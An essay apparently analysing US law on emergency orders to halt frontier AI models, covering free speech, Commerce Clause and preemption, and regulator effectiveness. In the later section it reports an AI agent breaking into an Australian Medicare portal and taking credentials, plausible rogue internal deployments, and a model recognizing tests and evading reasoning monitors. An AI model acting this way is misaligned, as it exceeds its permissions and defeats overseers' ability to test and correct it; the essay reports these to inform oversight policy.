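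If the Secretary leaves the model running but forbids it to discuss certain topics in biology, the order harms far fewer customers than blocking the model entirely, but it may be harder to defend on free speech grounds because it depends on content. Cutting the model off from the internet would avoid this problem, because it restricts what the model can do without singling out topics. That works for a runaway agent but not for a model that helps people make pathogens, because the text itself is dangerous.

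Something like a topic restriction has already happened without a formal order. Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and the Commerce Department had reviewed those filters in private talks. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* compares this to the old licensing of printing presses, which left people free to talk but controlled their means of reaching a large audience. The comparison fits the users' position, but they would struggle to prove in court which filters the government had demanded and which Anthropic had chosen.

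Northlight has a very weak free speech argument against the third order. The company isn't publishing anything, and no customer loses access to information. Its engineers read the model's answers, and some may use it to draft papers, but they can still write and publish those papers without it. If the model mostly runs experiments and edits code, the order looks like a laboratory safety rule. A ban on training would be similarly easy to defend, as long as it didn't stop researchers from discussing their methods.

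The law therefore gives the government the least help in stopping the publication of weights, where delay is most dangerous because officials can't recall weights once they are published. A court could block publication for a few days while it examined the evidence, as *Freedman* allows for a licensing scheme with prompt review.

A broad victory in court could also hurt developers. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if courts protected every use of an existing model, the government would try to stop companies from training advanced models at all. Under the cases above, the government would have a stronger legal position in restricting training than in restricting use.

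An order meant to punish a company for its opinions would be unlawful even if models weren't speech. A federal judge has ruled that the Department of War retaliated against Anthropic in this way.

### Reports that a company must write

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. This affects emergency orders indirectly, because a regulator needs companies' reports to know when to issue one. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts choose among three tests:

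- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates the content of speech.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

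Two 2024 Ninth Circuit rulings made such laws harder to defend in California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but not to discuss disputed political topics in the state's terms. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. Those assessments were for state officials, not the public, so a reporting requirement isn't necessarily lawful just because the reports are confidential.

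The first major test of an AI transparency law is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet. He also warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the case was still pending when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in June.

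California's SB 53, which is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, each require companies to provide several kinds of information. An incident report that says which systems an agent entered, and when, is mostly factual and should be the easiest requirement to defend. The requirement to publish a safety framework is somewhat more open to challenge. A framework resembles the company policies that the *X Corp.* court thought a state could require companies to disclose, but these laws also require the company to have a framework in the first place.

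Risk assessments are the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because the company has to state a judgment. The Ninth Circuit has rejected mandatory cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger, and experts also disagree about the danger of AI catastrophes. A state would be safer asking for the company's own assessment than making it repeat an official warning. The regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use in the July FRONTIER Act raise the same problem. Congress could reduce it by asking for test results and records of what the agents did, and letting government staff draw the conclusions.

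### The California initiative's free-speech clause

Oldham anticipated some of these challenges. A clause in his withdrawn initiative said that the measure required no approval to publish ideas, information or expression protected by the US or California constitution. The clause described the rules on new capabilities as regulating commercial products, not the content they generate. It also said that courts would apply strict scrutiny to any order restricting protected expression because of its content.

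The first sentence would have helped the commission very little, because it exempted only protected expression, and the two sides would be disputing what was protected. It could even have hurt the commission's case on open-weight models. The initiative separately required an assessment before a company released a model's weights. If a court decided that weights were protected expression, the first sentence would have given the company a second reason, in the initiative's own text, to ignore that requirement.

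Describing the rules as product regulation might have been a little more useful, because judges consider a law's stated purpose as well as what it does. In the AB 2013 case, xAI argued that the law was really meant to root out bias in training data. The judge rejected this partly because the statute didn't mention bias.

Oldham's text was less helpful on that point. One of its five categories of harm was the manipulation of elections and "public discourse" through AI-generated content and targeted persuasion. A commission that delayed a model because it was too persuasive about politics would have been regulating speech, however the initiative described it. The clause was meant to limit this category to deception and fake accounts in elections, but the category's definition was broader. The clause also protected platforms that carry their users' expression, but not systems that generate expression,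 so it would not have covered an ordinary chatbot.

The promise of strict scrutiny added little, since a court would normally apply that test to such an order. Two other provisions would have helped the commission more in court. The 72-hour court hearing would have met much of what *Freedman* requires. The initiative also made each category of harm independent of the others, so a judge could have struck down the democracy category and left the commission's power over safety risks in place.

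## State regulators and federal law

A state order that survived a free speech challenge could still be struck down for interfering too much with business in other states or for conflicting with federal law. A federal regulator faces neither limit. These two limits matter in California, where the state government's November report recommended a shutdown power.

### The power to protect residents

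States have a general "police power" to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, whereas Congress can legislate only on subjects that the Constitution gives it, such as commerce among the states. States use the police power to license doctors, close dirty restaurants and quarantine the sick. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination as a use of this power.

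Oldham based his withdrawn California initiative on the same power. An order to stop a dangerous model fits that tradition, and California wouldn't need permission from Congress to issue one. The harder questions are how far beyond California the order could apply and whether Congress has preempted state regulation of the subject.

### What the Commerce Clause leaves to the states

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court also reads it as an unwritten limit on the states. Lawyers call this limit the "dormant" Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

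Judges are strictest about state laws that favour local businesses over competitors from other states, and almost always strike them down. California couldn't let a San Francisco company sell a model while barring a Seattle company from selling an equally dangerous one.

Under the *Pike* test, a state law that treats everyone alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would show where such good fruit came from. The grower already had a packing plant just across the California border, and the Court thought Arizona's interest too slight to make the company build a second one for about $200,000.

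Some older cases also suggested that a state can't control business outside its borders. Pork producers relied on them in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to challenge a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of larger pens. The Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' case, and all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. Three justices thought judges couldn't weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, but six kept the *Pike* test in some form, so a developer could still use it.

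*Ross* may also leave some protection for transactions that have little to do with the state regulating them. In 2015, the federal appeals court that covers California struck down a state rule requiring Californians to pay artists a royalty when they resold art in other states, because the seller's home in California wasn't enough to justify the rule. A developer based in San Francisco would certainly cite that decision, though lawyers can dispute how much of it survives *Ross*.

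### A California order against a model served worldwide

Suppose Eastmark, the fictional developer with the runaway agents, has its headquarters in San Francisco and runs its model in data centres in California and Texas. A state regulator could order it to:

- stop serving users in California;
- switch off the computers in California, including those that serve customers in Ohio;
- switch off the computers in Texas as well.

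The order to stop serving Californians is easy to defend after *Ross*, because a state can decide what companies sell within its borders. Switching off the computers in California would hurt customers in Ohio, but states have always been able to close a dangerous factory whose customers live elsewhere. Eastmark would have to rely on *Pike*.

The order covering Texas is the most doubtful. California could answer that Eastmark's staff in San Francisco control the computers in Texas, and its case would be strong if the agents on those computers were attacking pipelines in California. If the danger were no greater in California than elsewhere, Eastmark could compare the order to the art royalty.

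The *Pike* test fits this problem badly because it counts local benefits. Suppose that a 14-day worldwide suspension costs Eastmark and its customers $20 million a day, or $280 million in all, and prevents $1.6 billion in expected harm. If a tenth of both the cost and the harm falls in California, the comparison depends on what the judge counts:

| | Everywhere | As *Pike* might count it |
|---|---|---|
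| Benefit of the order | $1.6 billion | $160 million (in California) |
| Cost of the order | $280 million | $252 million (outside California) |

The order's total benefit is almost six times its cost, but its benefit to California is smaller than its cost to everyone else. Eastmark could still lose, because a court might not find $252 million "clearly excessive" and judges are reluctant to put a price on lives. But California would have a stronger case if it cited a specific threat to its own residents.

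A regulator could avoid most of this litigation by protecting only Californian users. Such an order would be the easiest to defend in court but the least useful in this emergency, because the agents could keep attacking the pipelines from elsewhere, as they could under a restriction limited to Europe.

### How the California initiative limited its reach

Oldham chose the cautious approach. His text let companies meet their obligations with filters, access controls and monitoring that applied only in California. The commission couldn't reject these safeguards for being local if they protected Californians as well as broader ones would. The measure couldn't make a company change how a model worked for users outside the state.

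The commission also had almost no control over training in other states. It couldn't demand changes to training as a condition of approving a new model unless the training used infrastructure in California or data taken unlawfully from Californian users. Northlight, the other fictional developer, could have kept its researchers in San Francisco and trained its next model in Nevada. The commission could still have delayed the model's release in California, but not required safer training.

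These limits are reasonable for harms that a company can prevent separately in each state, such as a chatbot giving Californian patients bad medical advice. They make much less sense for catastrophes, because someone could use the unfiltered version in Nevada to design a pathogen and release it in Los Angeles. A Californian filter wouldn't protect Californians from that, and the commission couldn't order a change to the Nevadan service.

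The same contradiction would have affected an emergency order. One clause gave the commission authority over deployment activity in California, which would include Eastmark's computers there. Under another, nothing in the measure required changes for users outside the state. Eastmark could have cited the second clause to keep those computers running for users in Ohio, and a judge would have had to decide which clause prevailed.

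Northlight could also have tried to escape the measure by moving its main research site and 21 of its 120 Californian AI staff out of the state, leaving it below the threshold of 100. The measure required 90 days' notice of such a move and let the commission disregard transactions designed mainly to evade the law while keeping operations in California. Northlight might therefore have remained covered, because 99 of its AI staff would still have been in the state.

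Oldham's clause most vulnerable to legal challenge let the commission attach conditions to transfers of important AI assets to companies outside its authority, and perhaps to a company's relocation out of state. A company that moved its research from San Francisco to San Diego would have faced no such conditions. Making it harder to leave the state is close to Arizona's restriction on shipping cantaloupes out of state, and a court might have treated it as discrimination. The requirement to give notice would have been easier to defend.

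### Whether frontier AI is a federal matter

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that states should leave the regulation of frontier AI development to the federal government (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He made three arguments. First, the Constitution's framers gave the federal government responsibility for threats to the whole country, and AI that helps people make biological weapons is such a threat. Second, each state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. Third, people in other states can't vote out the Californian legislators whose rules would shape the models they use.

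He distinguishes *Ross* by saying that "a pig is a pig", whereas models trained under different states' rules differ. A developer can't practically do 50 training runs that each take months, so one state's training rule would change the product for everyone. In his view, states should regulate how people use AI locally, and only Congress should regulate how companies develop it.

Frazier's best point is the one about training, and Oldham's limits on training rules effectively conceded it. But pork is a closer comparison than Frazier allows. The producers in *Ross* lost even though they argued that cuts from a single pig end up in many states, so farmers would have to change their methods nationwide. Frazier's argument is also weaker against an order to stop a model, because that doesn't require a company to train different versions for different states.

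The states have also not yet imposed the contradictory rules he feared. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Companies can write one safety framework for all three states.

Frazier denies that inaction by Congress gives the states permission to act. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, disagrees. He told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. The record on frontier AI supports him, since three states have passed laws and Congress has passed none. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide a federal law. Bullock notes that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 already took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53.

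But Bullock thinks the federal government will eventually have to do the serious work. Illinois requires audits but gave its officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and he doubts that any state could match the Commerce Department at supervising a complex programme for companies based elsewhere. These are good reasons for Congress to build a federal regulator, but they don't justify removing state powers before it works.

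### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can end this argument by statute. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law in several ways. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating something. It can also regulate a subject so completely that it leaves no room for the states, which lawyers call field preemption. In conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

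The closest precedent for a state-ordered halt is *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983). California had barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Two utilities argued that federal nuclear law overrode the ban.

The Supreme Court agreed that the federal government had almost complete control over nuclear safety. If California had stopped the plants because it thought they were unsafe, it would have been regulating in that federal field and contradicting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's judgment that they could operate safely. But Congress had left economic decisions about electricity to the states. California said that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers with the cost. The Court accepted this explanation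 and didn't search for a hidden safety motive.

It also found no conflict. A utility could obey both governments by not building a plant, because a federal licence allows one but doesn't require it. Although Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, it did not want to do so "at all costs".

California would have little difficulty with this kind of preemption now, because no federal statute approves frontier models or sets safety standards for them. That could change under a licensing law such as Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act. If federal officials licensed a model as safe enough and California then halted it as too dangerous, the developer could argue that the state was overruling the federal decision. California couldn't plausibly defend an order to prevent mass deaths as economic policy, though the initiative's rules on compensation for lost jobs would have been easier to defend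 that way. To issue such an order, the state would need Congress to preserve its authority expressly.

Oldham tried to settle the issue with a clause under which federal law could preempt the measure only if it did so explicitly or made it impossible to obey both laws. A state can't limit federal supremacy this way. The clause also contradicted the one before it, under which the measure's requirements would give way if they would "frustrate" federal ones.

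### The administration's campaign against state laws

President Trump has tried to reduce state AI regulation without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order that told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

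In the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), issued on January 9, the attorney general objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The Commerce Department was supposed to identify onerous state laws by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Neither the order nor the memo cancels a state law. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that Commerce must refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must then block the law. Until then, companies still have to comply.

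The main lawsuit challenged Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in areas such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) called this the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

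The court paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), but never decided whether the law was valid. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. The administration could reasonably count this as a success, though the lawsuits may not have been the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before either suit.

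The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI discrimination law, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). That argument wouldn't apply to SB 53's incident reports or to an order stopping a cyberattack, so the case is weak evidence about whether a state can halt a frontier model.

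The FTC took a different approach on July 1, when it sought comments on a proposed policy statement declaring a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had repealed the law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding rule if Congress has given it that power, but a policy statement isn't binding.

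In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of the government's views but did not sue Minnesota itself. None of these actions has challenged the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

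### From a ban on state laws to a federal floor

The White House also asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 framework said states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would still have let states enforce general child protection laws.

Reps. Obernolte and Trahan made a similar division in their June discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have enforced general laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model's release.

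Bullock expects that judges would have read this clause broadly. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban was such a rule in practice. The clause would probably also have blocked a state AI law that companies could obey only by changing how they train models, even if legislators had written it as a rule about sales.

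The draft defined development to include deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. A state licence for new models would therefore almost certainly have been invalid, while a state order against a model already in use might have been valid. Bullock thought the draft's federal safety rules were the best yet. But he thought the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because it would also have blocked stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029. He would have accepted a narrower exchange in which Congress replaced only the state rules it was duplicating.

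The July FRONTIER Act, a House bill, came much closer to that. Section 9 would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Although the text says "new," the office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at existing state laws. The bill would preserve general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

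None of the three areas covers a power to halt a model, so California could argue that it is free to issue an emergency order. However, it would lose the power to demand its own incident reports and audits, which are the best evidence for such an order. Its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports, but Congress would decide what they contained and how quickly they arrived.

Hashim and colleagues noted that the December 2026 proposals all leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan calls this "floor preemption" in her summary of her revised bill, and Broadband Breakfast explains that it would displace only weaker state laws. The table shows how each text might affect a state's power to halt a model.

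| Text | State laws it would displace | Could a state still halt a model? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 discussion draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Probably only after release |
| July FRONTIER Act (bill) | New duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Probably, unless the order conflicted with federal law |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | State AI laws | Depends on the final wording |
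| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Includes state powers to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not on those grounds |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Laws less protective than the federal one | Yes, if its law counts as more protective |
| MONITOR Act (bill) and SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | No stronger state laws | Yes, if its law counts as stronger |

Some supporters of state regulation would accept a narrower role for the states. ARI would let Congress take over specific tasks, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, but only after Congress enacts a strong federal system. States could still legislate outside areas closely tied to national security, which ARI lists as cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Most of these texts provide for emergency orders to address those same dangers, so ARI's compromise could eventually leave the power to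 issue such orders mainly with the federal government.

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is stronger, and the answer isn't always obvious. Suppose California required a short incident report within 48 hours, while federal law required a detailed one within 72. California's report would arrive sooner but contain less information. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring each duty to be compared separately, so that a company had to meet the earlier deadline and also file the fuller report.

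Even a clear floor wouldn't remove the Commerce Clause problem. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), New Hampshire stopped a company from exporting cheap hydroelectric power, relying on a federal statute that preserved the state's lawful authority over such exports. The Supreme Court held that the statute only preserved existing authority and didn't permit the state to burden interstate commerce in ways the Constitution otherwise forbids. Congress can give that permission, but it must be unmistakably clear, so a statute meant to let California switch off Eastmark's computers in Texas should say so explicitly.

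## Would such a regulator work, and could it be misused?

A regulator with sound legal authority can still learn of a danger too late, or use its power against a company that has merely annoyed the government. None of the proposed US regulators exists yet, so nobody can measure how well they perform. But events in 2026 offer some evidence about the conditions they would work in. AI agents broke into government websites, outside evaluators spent weeks inside an AI company, and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) blacklisted one of its suppliers.

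### Whether the regulator would know in time

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, supports the July FRONTIER Act, a House bill, partly because its IVOs would see a very large developer's full operations and records. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has already done something similar with companies' permission. In the first half of 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. An outsider who could test only public products would have struggled to find this.

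METR's staff also give the best reason for doubt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A regulator also can't hear about an incident until somebody notices it, and in Australia that took a long time.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up government spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't find the figure, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer. OpenAI was using the model internally, without the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies without permission that month. OpenAI said that no records about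 individual patients or crimes had leaked.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some of the later steps.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
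| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency reads the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells Australia's cyber intelligence service | 88 |
| About September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
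| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

If the July bill's 72-hour reporting deadline had applied and the clock had started on August 12, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 15, almost four weeks before it wrote to Australia. But nearly two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that time. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would then have had to warn the Australians.

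The first report may be wrong, too. OpenAI wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, Stanciuc reported that the model had taken login credentials from the Medicare portal. An official who judged the danger from the email alone would have underestimated it.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A regulator could make companies less likely to wait by asking for a short first notice and a fuller report later, though it would also need someone to monitor its inbox overnight.

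### What evaluators see and what they may publish

METR's work at Anthropic in the fall tested how much an outsider can learn when the company cooperates. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there and interviewed staff about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

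The public can't check that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full version, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, though she accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

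A law could solve much of this problem for the regulator, though not for the public. METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and under the July bill an IVO would see unredacted records and report to the government. But even with every document, a Secretary of Commerce might still not know whether AI research had sped up by a third or tripled. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

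Outside readers have nonetheless caught things that a company's public statements left out. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than double. The private version added that the figure might plausibly be more than double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

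The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR could publish these objections but could not make Anthropic act on them.

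Models are also becoming harder to test reliably. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass an examination and then cause harm in use.

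A model that behaves well when it recognizes a test can greatly increase the number of tests needed to catch it misbehaving. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the tester needs about 30,000, and if it recognizes and behaves perfectly in every test, no number of tests will reveal the misbehavior.

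The alternative is to examine what models do in real work. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, but only by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. A regulator would therefore gain more from the power to inspect companies' logs and make companies search them promptly than from more laboratory tests.

### Eighteen months and five doublings

Most of the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would start 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem and "a very, very long wait". Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, the growth during any delay is:

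growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Five doublings in eighteen months would multiply that by 32, to 864 hours, or about five months of 40-hour weeks.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days: the longest provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 180 days: the time that bill allows for writing its first rules | 1.6 | 3 times |
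| 18 months: the wait for most of the SAFE AI Act draft | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 years: the longest gap between the July bill's threshold reviews | 6.7 | About 100 times |

The estimate mostly concerns software tasks with answers that a computer can check, so it doesn't mean that models would be 32 times as dangerous. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A regulator with too few testers therefore can't yet ask a model to write good tests for it.

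The trend could also slow. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original graph. At that rate, growth over 18 months would be about 23-fold instead of 32-fold, which is still far too much for a regulator to expect rules written for one generation of models to fit the next.

King's answer is to keep technical standards out of the statute and let IVOs update their tests as models change. That is a good argument that the system would stay current once it was running, but it wouldn't get the system running sooner, and the largest developers might not need an IVO until about 18 months after enactment.

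Some people in the industry expect the critical period to come before new rules take effect. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, according to Hashim. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, wants California to move faster. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), it recommended that the governor call a special session or use his existing powers.

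An agency needs time to hire people and write fair standards, but much less time to receive an incident report or send a few experts to a company that has already let METR in. I would start those two duties on the day the law takes effect and leave the detailed standards for later. The Secretary would then have some evidence during the months when the emergency power was the only strong tool available.

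### Models that nobody can recall

Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he had expected the California report's "kill switch" to be "kind of silly", but was pleasantly surprised by its advice on emergency shutdowns. The report's recommendations are not legally binding. The main doubt about any such power is that an official can stop a model only if someone still controls it. The committee of British MPs made this point about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy.

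The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. The gap may be larger in the most dangerous areas. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

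These figures suggest how long a halt stays useful against misuse. Under the July bill, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, about four and a half months. By then, an open-weight model might match the halted one in general ability but still trail it in hacking. The halt would have given companies time to repair software or hospitals time to prepare, but renewing it for a year would achieve much less. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide, because a model can score well overall and still be unable to help with a particular weapon.

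A halt works better against a runaway agent. If the agent depends on its developer's computers, as in the fictional Eastmark case, switching them off ends the attack, regardless of what other companies have released. This would also stop the rogue deployments that METR considered plausible, provided that the agents haven't copied the model elsewhere. An early order could also prevent a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

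Halting one company's model leaves its competitors' models available. If Eastmark's and Northlight's models can both help design a pathogen, an attacker would respond to a halt on only Eastmark's by using Northlight's. The Secretary could issue a second order, but would need evidence about Northlight's model. An IVO that tested several companies' models for the same ability could provide that evidence.

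Emergency orders would disrupt users. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided that Anthropic's Claude was a risk to its systems, yet it allowed up to 180 days to remove it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). This suggests how long a dependent organization might need to change models. An emergency order could require a hospital or a bank to stop using a model immediately.

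One remedy is to let the company replace the halted model with an older one. The July bill's orders normally cover later models built from the dangerous one, but not its predecessors. Customers would lose some quality, though most could keep working. Regulators could also require essential services to practise switching suppliers, much as hospitals test their backup generators. These exercises would show whether a service's software runs on the replacement model.

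### Who writes the rules

"The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said when he welcomed the state's report. He and the advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate with ARI in September fear that companies will set their own rules. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an agency that should serve the public comes to serve the industry. This can happen without bribery, because an official may hear from companies every day and rarely from the public.

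Anthropic's leaked draft bill is the clearest recent example of a company trying to write the law that would regulate it. Hashim reported that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also displace state AI laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI said that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can develop over time.

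The draft shows that a company tried to influence Congress, not that it succeeded. Seven weeks after the leak, Congress had three stronger proposals before it. Companies also have information that legislators need. The risk of capture is probably greater later, when reporters have stopped covering the issue and officials are writing technical rules that few people read.

King sees industry expertise as a strength of the July bill. He expects engineers who used to work at large AI companies to set up IVOs. In his view, competition will improve these organizations, because no developer wants to hire one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. The threat of losing a licence would discourage careless work.

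His argument about competition is weaker when the customer is the company under assessment. A developer has reason to avoid both an IVO that wastes time and one that insists on another month of tests, and either could be called "slow". The threat of losing a licence helps only if officials can judge the reports, which the FAA struggled to do with the 737 MAX. According to Bullock, California's report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the IVOs. That choice may affect the quality of the IVOs' work more than the rules on their qualifications do.

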